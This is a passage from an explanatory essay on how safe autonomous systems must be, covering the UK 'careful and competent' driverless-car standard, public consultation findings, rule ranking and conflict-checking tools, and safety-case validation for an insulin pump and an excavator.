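Most drivers can be safer than average. Suppose nine drivers cause one crash each over some period and a tenth, who drinks, causes 11. The average is two, so nine of the ten are better than average. A car 10% safer than average would cause 1.8 crashes over the same period. Replacing all ten drivers with such cars would cut the total from 20 to 18, but it would also put each of the nine careful drivers in a car that crashes more often than they do. They would benefit from having the tenth driver off the road, but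 might still reasonably refuse to give up driving.

The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales also observe that people tolerate risks better when they are familiar, voluntary or come with an obvious benefit. For a pedestrian, the risk from a stranger's robotaxi is none of these. The commissions also raise a moral objection to requiring only that driverless cars match the average safety of human drivers. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. Under an average standard, an occasional crash as bad as a drunk driver's would become an acceptable part of the system, with nobody to punish.

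Such demands may soften with experience. Some participants in the 2026 workshops expected to want much stronger proof of safety before the cars arrived than afterwards. According to the *Automated vehicles* consultation, *Safety first?*, a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, although making the cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support.

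### What the 2026 workshops found

DG Cities and its partners also ran the workshops, and their report is the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). They held six workshops, with drivers and non-drivers in separate sessions, for 84 people in total. Fifteen drivers and 14 non-drivers took part in Leicester, and the same numbers took part in Stirling, a smaller city. The rural workshops, for Acle in Norfolk and nearby villages, had 15 drivers and 11 non-drivers.

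Participants talked about their own experience of the roads, watched a video about automated vehicles and questioned an expert. The organisers then introduced the "careful and competent" benchmark and gave the groups scenarios and types of evidence to sort. The organisers also showed them casualty figures and a graph of driving quality that ran from dangerous to careful and competent. Participants filled in an online survey several days before the workshop and another afterwards.

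| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support nearly doubled, mostly because fewer people were unsure. Explaining the phrase seems to have caused much of the change. At first, many participants did not think it meant better than average driving. One thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others in Stirling wanted a standard at or above the top 5%. People accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was higher than average.

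This makes the 72.6% harder to interpret. The organisers presented careful and competent driving as a "golden standard" in their graph, and their report recommends defining it as the standard of only the very best drivers. The government's draft principles refer instead to drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules, which could describe many people on an ordinary day. Participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the one the government proposes. They did apply the standard strictly when the organisers described road incidents to them. They rarely found enough to excuse the driver, and usually concluded that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash.

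Most drivers in all three places thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the urban non-drivers did. These non-drivers talked about frequent crashes and impatient drivers, and said they felt unsafe near home. Some of them conceded that bad driving is easier to remember than good driving.

Casualty figures mostly strengthened these opinions. People who thought well of drivers considered the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to the amount of driving, while people who thought badly of them considered it high. A few rural non-drivers changed their answer from yes to no. Everyone had the same figures, so the remaining disagreement was largely about how many casualties are too many, and more statistics would probably not have resolved it.

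The sample was small, and the researchers did not choose it to represent the country. "None of the urban non-drivers" means none of 14 people in one city. The study also had no comparison group that filled in both surveys without attending, so the results can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of spending time with an expert or wanting to please the hosts. The study is better evidence of how people misunderstand the benchmark than of how many would support it.

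### Which humans, in which cars

People who agree on a safety margin over human drivers can still disagree about which drivers to use as the baseline. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, wanted automated vehicles to match a competent person driving with the most advanced driver assistance available in Britain. The car that person drives can determine whether an automated vehicle counts as safer. The Department for Transport cites a finding that cars with low-speed automatic emergency braking had 38% fewer rear-end crashes than equivalent cars without it. If drivers without the system have 100 such crashes, drivers with it have 62. An automated car that had 70 would have 30% fewer than the first group but 13% more than the second.

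The right comparison depends partly on what the automated vehicle replaces and where it operates. If it carries people who would otherwise have bought a new car, it should be compared with drivers of new cars. Respondents told the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart that an automated bus service should be compared with other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole. Mobileye used American statistics to offer a rough benchmark of one accident per 50,000 hours of driving. The commissions preferred a comparison with British drivers, because road deaths in some American states were more than four times as high.

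Others did not want a human benchmark at all. Momentum Transport Consultancy told the commissions that the standard should not be based on people, because the aim was to eliminate collisions rather than reduce them. A rural non-driver at the workshops also said that the standard shouldn't depend on "what humans do". An urban non-driver disagreed, arguing that society does not ban everyone from driving after one accident, so automated cars deserve some of the same leniency. Several industry respondents in 2025 considered the human comparison unnecessary because they thought the safety case required by the UN regulation was already sufficient.

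Even supporters of a human benchmark may struggle to apply it. The Urban Transport Group, which represents city transport authorities, found "safer than the average" intuitively right but difficult to measure.

### Behaviour or results

Workshop participants easily described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space and staying calm. They rarely thought of it in terms of casualty rates, which most knew little about.

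People agree less about how automated cars should behave once they get specific, and no single car could meet all their wishes on the same country lane. Rural non-drivers wanted the cars to always follow the Highway Code, except to avoid an accident. Rural drivers wanted them to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone else. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted them to go more slowly than human drivers.

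RoSPA gives the example of an autonomous car that stops abruptly at an amber light and gets hit from behind because the following driver expected it to carry on. Trials could show how often this happens, but whether the car should adapt to a bad human habit or drivers should learn to leave more room is partly a question of values.

In the 2025 call for evidence, some respondents wanted regulators to judge cars by measurable outcomes rather than by how closely they resemble a good driver. RoSPA considered outcome statistics insufficient. It wanted authorities to examine how a system makes decisions and whether it can tell when it does not understand a situation, because a good record in familiar conditions is little evidence of how the system will perform in unfamiliar ones.

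Respondents disagreed more sharply about near misses. Most who discussed incident reporting wanted companies to report near misses, as a warning before anyone gets hurt. Some industry respondents said that such measures were neither useful nor practical for evaluating an automated system, and another respondent pointed out that there is usually no human data to compare them with. Both sides could be right, because near-miss data may reveal a new fault in a fleet without showing whether the fleet is safer than people. The two sides would first have to agree on what a near miss is, and some respondents asked the government to define the term.

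### Who bears the risk and who certifies

Transport for London told the commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the city in 2019, compared with 575 people in cars. Technology that mainly protected car occupants would therefore not address most of these deaths and serious injuries. The Motorcycle Action Group feared that automated vehicles would increase the danger to its members.

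Fairness appeared to be the least controversial subject in the 2025 call for evidence. Of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question, 85% wanted a safety principle on equality and fairness, but they had different ideas of what it should cover. Many worried that sensors would fail to recognise wheelchair users or people with darker skin. One respondent included fair pricing and services for neglected areas, and another thought that cars should meet a higher standard around pedestrians. The 10% who disagreed argued, among other things, that the UN regulation already covered the matter or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety.

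The question also did not ask what supporters would give up. A person can favour fairness in general and still accept two more injured pedestrians in exchange for 52 fewer injuries to other people, the choice in the earlier invented example. RoSPA would also count people who stop walking or cycling because they are afraid of the cars, a harm that crash statistics do not include.

Participants in the Department for Transport's research workshops agreed unusually widely about certification. None suggested that companies should set their own standards, and many rejected the idea without being asked. They preferred independent certification, ideally by a government body. Some of those who responded in writing in 2025 also criticised the planned reliance on manufacturers' safety cases, and contrasted it with how Britain licenses drivers and regulates medicines. Industry respondents were more worried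 about duplication, and wanted Britain to add nothing to the UN requirements.

HORIBA MIRA, an engineering and vehicle-testing company, suggested to the commissions that countries agree on the tests internationally, and that each then decide which results are acceptable to its own population. Testers would answer the factual question of how a car performs, while national governments would make the value judgement about whether that is good enough.

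### The argument from delay

The strongest argument against a demanding standard is that people will die before cars can meet it. Kalra and Groves's 2017 RAND report compared releasing cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, and favoured early release. The British motor industry's trade body made the same argument to the commissions, warning of "needless casualties".

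Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year on the journeys that automated cars could take over. Suppose also that automated cars 10% safer than human drivers are ready now, and that cars 75% safer will be ready in five years. Releasing the first cars immediately saves 10 lives a year, or 50 before the better cars arrive. If experience on the road also brings the better cars forward by a year, that saves another 65 lives, because 25 people die in the fifth year instead of 90.

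RoSPA accepts that a higher standard may delay the technology, but believes that early crashes could delay it more by forcing companies to suspend their services and damaging public trust. In the example, the better cars save 75 lives a year, so a scandal over the early cars that kept the better ones off the road for eight months would cancel the 50 lives saved. Whether early release saves lives on balance therefore depends on how quickly the cars improve with use and how the public reacts to crashes. These are questions of fact, but nobody can answer them with much confidence in advance.

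The calculation also counts all deaths equally. Early release might save a net 10 lives a year by saving 15 car occupants while killing 5 more pedestrians. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose new risks on people who never agreed to them could accept all these numbers and still object. Supporters of early release can only reply that waiting also harms people who did not choose it, the victims of human drivers.

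Waymo's record suggests that a standard well above the average would not necessarily keep every company off the road, so the choice is less stark than it was in 2017. Such a standard could still keep out newcomers with less evidence. Five AI, a British developer, told the commissions that too high a standard would be an unachievable hurdle "to obtain (and prove)" before release. Proving that a system meets the standard may be harder than meeting it. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a death rate ten times lower takes ten times as many miles without a death, or 2.75 billion instead of 275 million on the American figures.

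A government can avoid most of that delay without lowering the standard by not demanding statistical proof before release. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart recommended roughly this. Before release, officials would judge the developer's evidence from trials and simulation, using the standard as a guide to what to expect. Afterwards, a regulator would compare the cars' record with the standard, and could require improvements or take the cars off the road if they fell short.

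## Reaching and recording a decision when stakeholders differ

People may never agree on how safe a machine should be, but its developer still has to build it to one standard. How the developer chooses that standard affects whether people who wanted a different one can accept it, and whether anyone can work out the reasons for the choice years later.

### Preparing the discussion

The organisers of a consultation should start by listing who would bear the system's risks and who would benefit. With robotaxis, passengers and the operator benefit most, while pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers bear a risk they did not choose. With a care robot, the list includes visitors its camera will record and the carer who has to come when it calls. People who did not choose to use a system are easy to overlook because they are not customers, and an open invitation may not reach them. For example, no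 disability group answered the British government's 2025 call for evidence.

The Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to consult certain groups about its safety principles. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that these were organisations representing road users, road safety groups and self-driving vehicle businesses. "Road users" is a broad category that includes wheelchair users and lorry drivers, so the government could comply without hearing from either.

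Participants also need a specific decision to discuss, such as "Should this car carry passengers in Leicester after dark from next spring, and if not, what would have to change?" This is easier to answer than "How safe should driverless cars be?", which people may interpret differently, and it makes the options clear. If the law has already ruled something out, the organisers should say so.

It helps to collect views separately before bringing people together, because in a joint meeting the less confident may defer to the experts. The Department for Transport did this fairly well in its workshops, with a survey beforehand and separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. In a mixed session, the urban non-drivers might not have said how badly they thought other people drove.

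*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured method. Ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users first agree on broad principles, such as respect for a person's autonomy. They then choose something observable to stand in for each principle, such as the person's consent, and check that the machine can detect it. They write rules only after that. If disagreement persists, the developer may have to cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good outcome. But this gives objectors something close to a veto, and if the project is cancelled, the people the machine would have helped go without that help.

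Finally, participants should know who will decide. Wolmar (2026) complains in *London is the big test for driverless cars* that central government, rather than Transport for London, is setting the timetable for driverless services in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) has a section on who decides whether these services may run. Its criteria for consent include congestion and accessibility as well as road danger. Someone who mainly objects to congestion would be wasting their time on a national consultation about safety principles.

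### Ways of settling a difference

A shared definition may settle a disagreement about language, such as the one over "careful and competent" in the workshops. But people can agree on a definition because it is vague. For example, they might all want cars to be predictable but disagree about whether a car that always brakes for an amber light is predictable. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supports the government's draft principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

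Another approach combines an overall target with a limit on how much any group's injuries may rise. In the earlier invented example, total injuries fall from 100 to 50 but pedestrian injuries rise from 10 to 12. Suppose the stakeholders agree that the total must fall by at least 40% and that no group's injuries may rise by more than 10%. The system fails because pedestrian injuries rise by 20%, though it would pass if the limit were 20%. A numerical limit gives stakeholders something definite to negotiate over, but the decision then depends on that number, and there may be no principled way to choose it.

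Stakeholders can also restrict the operating context. If they disagree about the risk to pedestrians at night, the developer could start with a daytime service without anyone having to change their mind. But a restriction can exclude the people who need the service most, such as night workers with no bus home. Daytime driving also provides little evidence about driving in the dark, so stakeholders may have the same disagreement when the developer proposes a night service.

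In a staged release, the developer starts with a few vehicles. The parties should agree before the launch what would stop the trial, because a developer with money at stake can explain away almost any single incident afterwards. Injuries are too rare to be a good stopping condition in a small pilot. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.08 injuries in a pilot of 100,000 miles. A system five times as dangerous would still have about a two-in-three chance of finishing the pilot without one. A specific behaviour, such as a single failure to give way at a pedestrian crossing, is a better stopping condition.

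### Ranking the rules

Sometimes a car cannot obey all its rules at once, and someone has to decide which should give way. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed using a rulebook, a set of rules ranked by priority, as they did at the driverless car company nuTonomy. Each rule *r* gives an outcome *x* a score *r(x)* for how badly the outcome breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above it. Scores are more useful than a pass or fail because a car that has to break a rule should break it as little as possible.

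Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if every rule that *x* breaks more badly is outweighed by a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less badly:

$$\text{whenever } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-ranked } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

For example, if avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane, the car should cross a double line rather than hit an obstacle. Some pairs of rules can stay unranked. A car passing a parked vehicle can either cross the lane line to leave more room or stay in its lane and pass closer. A regulator with no preference can leave that choice to the manufacturer.

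Ranking rules can have unwelcome results. Censi and colleagues tested their planning software in a situation where two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car, travelling at 9.5 metres per second, couldn't stop in time. With one rule against all collisions, it swerved into the other lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake and so a slower impact. When the researchers ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road. Giving priority to blame therefore led to a harder crash. Koopman and Widen raise a similar objection to standards based on fault.

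Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate. They estimated that about 200 rules would cover all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore. The public could hardly rank that many, but Censi and colleagues would sort them into a dozen or so groups, which the public might be able to rank.

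A strict ranking also lets a tiny advantage on a high rule outweigh any disadvantage on a lower one. Suppose a car can pass a parked van with a crash risk of two in a billion, or wait behind it for ten minutes with a risk of one in a billion. If collision risk ranks first, the car waits. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by counting only the risk above a threshold:

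$$\max\{\text{risk} - \text{threshold},\, 0\}$$

With a threshold of five in a billion, both options score zero for collision risk, so the car follows a lower-priority rule about delay and passes the van. Someone still has to choose the threshold, which means deciding what is safe enough for each rule.

A single ranking also will not suit every situation. The experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) often put safety or practicality above obeying the law, but which reason prevailed depended on the circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, therefore treats its rankings as baselines that people can reorder for situations such as an approaching emergency vehicle. Stakeholders may also dispute each reordering.

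### The British government's reasons

A public authority can also hear everyone's views, make the decision itself and publish its reasons. The people it overrules may still disagree, but they know which arguments to answer. The June 2026 *Automated vehicles* consultation does this for the "careful and competent" standard.

The government's reasons for not proposing a higher standard largely repeat objections that respondents had raised the year before. Nobody had defined such a standard, and going beyond the UN regulation could slow authorisation and so delay the safety benefits.

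The argument about definitions is weak, because the 2025 call for evidence hadn't produced a clear definition of careful and competent driving either. Officials made their own by sorting the behaviours people mentioned into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. They could have tried the same for a higher standard. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner, which sounds considerably stricter than the British draft, though both use the same term.

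The argument about delay is stronger, but the consultation doesn't estimate how long the delay would be or how many injuries it would cause. The UN text also sets only a minimum, so a stricter British standard would add to it without contradicting it.

The government has better reasons for defining the standard by behaviour. Besides giving testers something to check before release, a description of good driving helps officials to judge a crash afterwards. Under the ten draft principles, self-driving vehicles should:

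1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they will operate

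Under the tenth principle, comparisons with human drivers should also use data from similar places and circumstances, so a comparison with drivers in Phoenix would not be enough.

The government left cyber security and explainability out of the ten principles and plans to deal with them elsewhere. The principles also don't cover seat belt use, passengers' wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigators, or the moment when a car hands control back to a person. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but a developer who validated a car only against the ten principles would miss some dangers.

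The principles were still a draft in late November 2026. Shortly after MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the Institute of the Motor Industry had pointed out another omission. The draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair the vehicles and recalibrate their equipment.

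### Finding clashes with software

Stakeholders can each propose a sensible rule, but no machine can obey all the rules if they conflict. Researchers at York, Toronto and other universities have developed software to find such conflicts in SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. People write these rules in something close to English, in the form "when an event happens, the machine must respond within a certain time, unless an exception applies".

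Calinescu and colleagues use the example of ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are, in plain words:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person doesn't agree to it. In that case, do not call for 4 minutes.

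The exception protects the person's autonomy and privacy. Suppose the person falls, doesn't agree to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The robot must call between minute 1 and minute 3, but it must not call before minute 4, so it will break a rule whatever it does. If the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, the rules clash whenever the period for making the call lies entirely within the ban:

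$$[a,\; a+2] \subseteq [0,\; 4], \quad \text{that is, whenever } 0 \le a \le 2$$

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, explain how their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, finds clashes of this kind:

1. The tool translates every rule into a logical statement about events and times.
2. It searches for a sequence of events in which the machine has broken no rule so far, but other rules forbid a required action for the whole time allowed.
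3. If it finds one, it displays the sequence and highlights the clauses responsible.
4. The stakeholders decide whether the situation could really happen and, if so, how to change the rules.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban from four minutes to one, so that the robot can always wait for it to end and still report a fire on time. The shorter ban also weakens the person's refusal when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept the four-minute ban in every other case. The software can show that two rules conflict, but people have to decide which interest should take priority.

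The rules also failed when a person was unconscious. The person couldn't agree to a call for help, so the robot would not make one when it was most needed. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban to responsive people, so the robot must be able to check whether someone is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and looking for a reaction. The software can find this kind of fault only if someone has specified that the robot must be able to get help for an unresponsive person. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which a rule protecting privacy and autonomy stops a system from alerting a caregiver.

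Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, including a robot that helps people dress and a system for detecting tree disease. The rules came from an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. These experts worked in small teams and had already reviewed the rules by hand. The tool took less than a minute per system.

| Problem | Number found |
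|---|---|
| Rules that clash in every situation | 0 |
| Rules that clash in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundant rules | 8 |
| Rules that stop the system from doing its job | 2 |
| Gaps that allow behaviour someone was worried about | 38 |

The table leaves out six reported gaps that the teams dismissed as false alarms. Each of the 20 clashes involved two or three rules and depended on a particular combination of circumstances, which helps explain why careful readers had missed them. The teams usually fixed a problem by adding a rule (60% of changes) or refining one (23%), and removed a rule in only 10% of cases.

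This is good evidence that the tool finds faults people overlook, but weaker evidence that it helps opponents reach agreement. The people who wrote the rules were co-authors of the paper, though they had not developed the tool. None of them took part as a patient or a carer, and there was no comparison group. The participants said they would have preferred to use the tool while writing the rules, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a later version in which people can write and check them in the same place.

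### Recording dissent in the safety case

In the safety case that Hawkins and colleagues propose, the main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe. They attach a definition of "sufficiently safe" to the claim, with a separate argument for why the definition is acceptable. They don't develop this argument, but it would be a natural place to record who disagreed with the definition and why.

A useful record would include the options, the people consulted, the person who decided and the reasons for the decision. It would include each objection in the objector's own words, since a developer's summary may make it sound weaker. It would also include the decision-maker's reasons for overruling the objection and the evidence that would justify reopening the question.

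Objections about facts and objections about values need different treatment. If a cycling group believes that the sensors miss unlit bicycles, the developer should test this and include the result with the evidence on hazards. If the group accepts the result but thinks the remaining risk to cyclists is unfair, the developer should record the disagreement in the safety case as unresolved.

In the invented example, the record might say that a pedestrians' group opposed releasing the cars until they slowed near crossings. It might add that the regulator approved the release anyway because total injuries would halve, but promised to reconsider if pedestrian injuries rose above 12 or if lower speeds proved practical. Anyone who later saw 15 pedestrian injuries would know that the original reasons no longer held.

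Developers may be reluctant to keep such a record, because an injured person's lawyer could quote the warning in court. But without the record, a developer would find it harder to show that it had taken the warning seriously. Regulators could make the record compulsory so that honest companies would not be at a disadvantage.

### Objections to consulting people

Critics may say that consultation is only for show. Wolmar, a long-time sceptic about driverless cars, writes that there has been no informed national discussion of their implications. The British government has asked for views several times, but the competent and careful driver standard it proposed in 2022 was essentially the same in 2026. The responses affected how officials described the standard more than how high they set it. Organisers can make it easier to judge whether a consultation had any influence by announcing beforehand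 which parts of the decision are still open and publishing afterwards what they changed and why.

Developers can also steer the process in their own favour, because a company that runs its own consultation chooses the participants, words the questions and supplies the facts. Excluding them would create other problems, because they often know best what is technically possible. Calinescu and colleagues observe that people without technical training often propose requirements that engineers cannot meet, while engineers overlook the subtleties of social and ethical rules. It would be better for someone independent to choose the participants and for critics to present evidence alongside the company. The organisers should also pay members of the public for their time, since company representatives attend as part of their jobs.

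A more theoretical objection is that a group may have no consistent ranking at all, even if each member does. Suppose three equally large groups rank three options for driverless cars:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Allow them everywhere now | Allow them on motorways only | Wait |
| Pedestrians | Allow them on motorways only | Wait | Allow them everywhere now |
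| Villagers | Wait | Allow them everywhere now | Allow them on motorways only |

The villagers would rather wait for cars that can handle country lanes well, but if the cars are coming now, they don't want to be left out. Two of the three groups prefer "everywhere" to "motorways only", two prefer "motorways only" to waiting, and two prefer waiting to "everywhere". Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet a few modest conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result.

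Majority voting doesn't produce a cycle if the only question is how strict a standard should be and people like each option less the further it is from their favourite. Organisers can therefore sometimes avoid a cycle by discussing strictness separately from where the cars may drive. If a cycle remains, someone with the authority to decide has to choose, and the record should say that a majority preferred another option. Rulebooks don't solve this problem. Censi and colleagues proved that a rulebook never ranks outcomes in a circle, but the proof assumes that people have already agreed on how to rank the rules.

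## Checking that the requirements cover the hazardous scenarios

Once developers have a definition of "sufficiently safe" and draft requirements, they have to check that the requirements deal with whatever could plausibly go wrong. Hawkins and colleagues set out a procedure for this in the SACE guidance. York published version 1.1 in July 2026, but its main changes concern verification, so the validation steps are much the same as in the 2022 edition.

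### From decisions to hazardous scenarios

The procedure starts with the operating context, and it is hard to choose how much detail to include. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the context has to distinguish children from adults rather than just list "people", because they differ in ways that affect safety. But each extra distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, and five features with four possible values each already give 1,024.

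Developers then break each operating scenario into steps. At some steps the machine has to determine whether a condition holds, such as whether an object is in its path, and at others it has to choose an action. For each choice, the developers list the options and work out what would result from each, given both the actual situation and the machine's assessment of it.

Hawkins and colleagues work through the case of a robot with an object in its path. It can carry on, slow down, go round the object or stop. If the robot has detected the object, going round it is safe and carrying on causes a collision. If it hasn't, nothing prompts it to go round. Stopping can also be hazardous, because a stationary robot may be an obstruction. False alarms matter too, because a car that wrongly detects a cyclist on a roundabout may stop unnecessarily and get hit from behind.

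The final description of a hazardous scenario leaves out what the machine detected or estimated, which is only a possible cause of the hazard. For example, "The car enters the roundabout with a cyclist to its right" covers both a car that failed to detect the cyclist and one that detected the cyclist but miscalculated the gap. A requirement that helps only when the car has detected the cyclist covers only part of the scenario.

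### One claim for each scenario

The developers next write the safe operating concept and validate it, which is Activity 11 in the guidance. They have to check three things:

- The safety requirements sufficiently mitigate every hazardous scenario on the list.
- The requirements are clear and unambiguous.
- Any fallback limits are sufficient in the conditions they are meant for, such as a broken sensor.

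The safety case has a separate claim for each scenario, so the developers have to explain in writing why meeting the concept would reduce the risk enough in that scenario. This is tedious, but it stops them from assuming that a long list of sensible requirements must cover everything.

Judging these claims requires a definition of "sufficiently", which Hawkins and colleagues take as given. Suppose an insulin pump takes ten minutes to respond to a fall in blood sugar. If the definition is "less harm than when nurses adjust the dose by hand", ten minutes may be acceptable. Under ALARP, someone would have to explain why the pump couldn't respond in two. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, has a similar objective in its guidance, which is for developers to define "acceptably safe behaviour". It expects them to explain and justify how they interpret loose words such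 as "appropriate".

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety cases in a project for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Under these templates, a developer can replace the claim "this system is safe" with "this system meets its requirements" only if the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask reviewers to write down "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one. This is useful because a reviewer who is asked whether a requirement looks adequate will often just say yes.

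### Checking an insulin pump

One of the examples in the SACE guidance is an autonomous insulin pump for intensive care. The exercise below combines some of its scenarios and requirements with invented ones. The figures are also invented, and clinicians would have to set the real ones. The draft concept has three requirements and a fallback limit:

- **Raise:** When blood sugar rises above the target range, the pump shall increase the infusion, up to the prescribed maximum.
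- **Lower:** When blood sugar falls below the target range, the pump shall reduce or stop the infusion.
- **Alarm:** The pump's alarms shall not unnecessarily distract nurses from their other tasks.
- **Fallback:** If the pump loses contact with the hospital's patient records, it shall keep the infusion rate unchanged until contact returns or a clinician acts.

| Hazardous scenario | What covers it | Result |
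|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar rises and the pump keeps the same rate | Raise | Covered |
| Blood sugar rises and the pump reduces the insulin | Raise | Covered |
| Blood sugar falls and the pump keeps the same rate | Lower | Covered |
| The pump has lost contact with the records, blood sugar falls and the pump keeps the same rate | Nothing, because the fallback requires this decision | Gap |
| Blood sugar stays low after the pump has stopped the insulin, and the pump sounds no alarm | Alarm | Too vague to tell |

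The fallback limit requires the pump to do exactly what other rows of the table list as dangerous. A clinician can step in, but nothing alerts the clinician to the problem. Somebody reading the four statements one at a time would probably approve them all. The fallback limit looks sensible by itself, because without the records the pump may not account for a doctor's change to the patient's feeding or drugs, so changing the dose could be a mistake.

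The developers could close the gap by adding two requirements. If the pump loses contact with the records, it shall alert a nurse within one minute. While out of contact, it shall stop the infusion and sound an alarm if blood sugar falls below 4 millimoles per litre, and sound an alarm without changing the dose if blood sugar rises above 12. The pump still may not increase the insulin by itself, because an overdose can kill quickly.

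The alarm requirement, from Hawkins and colleagues, has a different fault, because a developer could meet it with a pump that never makes a sound. It also leaves open who decides which alarms are unnecessary. Its purpose is still good, since nurses who hear constant alarms start to ignore them. A clearer version would require an audible alarm within 30 seconds whenever blood sugar is below 4, and allow only a message on the screen while blood sugar is in the target range and the pump is working normally.

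A defeater for the repaired table is that the pump can respond to low blood sugar only if its reading is right. If the sensor comes loose, the pump may keep receiving normal readings while the patient becomes ill. The developers need another row for this scenario and a requirement to sound an alarm when readings stop or become implausible. Repairs often add rows like this, so one pass through the table is rarely enough.

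### Sentence patterns

Many ambiguities come from the way people build sentences. Hawkins and colleagues recommend five standard patterns, each with its own keyword except the first:

| Type of requirement | Pattern | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies | The system shall... | The pump shall never exceed the prescribed maximum rate. |
| Follows an event | When..., the system shall... | When a nurse presses "stop", the pump shall stop the infusion. |
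| Handles something unwanted | If..., then the system shall... | If the sensor readings stop, then the pump shall sound an alarm. |
| Applies during a state | While..., the system shall... | While the battery is charging, the pump shall continue the infusion. |
| Applies only to some models | Where..., the system shall... | Where the pump has a spare battery, the pump shall show its charge. |

Writers can combine the keywords, as in Hawkins and colleagues' example of a robot that has to sound a warning when a person is present, but only while it is moving. The patterns require writers to state who must act and what triggers the action. They also make it easier to notice when a writer has used an event in place of a state. "When the alarm sounds, the robot shall stop" doesn't forbid the robot from starting again a second later, while "While the alarm is sounding, the robot shall remain stationary"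 does.

Patterns can't define the words used in them. In the robot example, "present" could mean within two metres, anywhere in the room or on the other side of a glass door. The guidance therefore suggests that each project keep a dictionary of its terms, including every term used to describe the operating context.

### How intent gets lost

Engineers eventually turn the requirements for a whole machine into requirements for its parts, and the purpose of a safe requirement can be lost in the process. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an autonomous excavator that "shall ensure maximum tilting angle is never exceeded", so that it doesn't topple over while digging. If the maximum is 15 degrees, the engineers might require the tilt sensor to be accurate to within half a degree, and the controller to order the arm to stop when the reported tilt reaches 15 degrees.

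Both parts can work as specified while the excavator breaks the requirement. If a loaded arm takes a second to stop and the machine is tilting at 3 degrees per second, the tilt may reach 18.5 degrees. The controller would have to act at 11.5 degrees to keep the tilt within 15. Its requirement uses the 15-degree figure copied from the machine's requirement, which was meant to stop the tilt from ever getting that far.

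The numerical limit may also not match the requirement's intent. How far an excavator can safely lean depends on the weight in the bucket, how far the arm reaches and how firm the ground is. An excavator that stays within a limit calculated for an empty bucket could still lean too far when the bucket is full.

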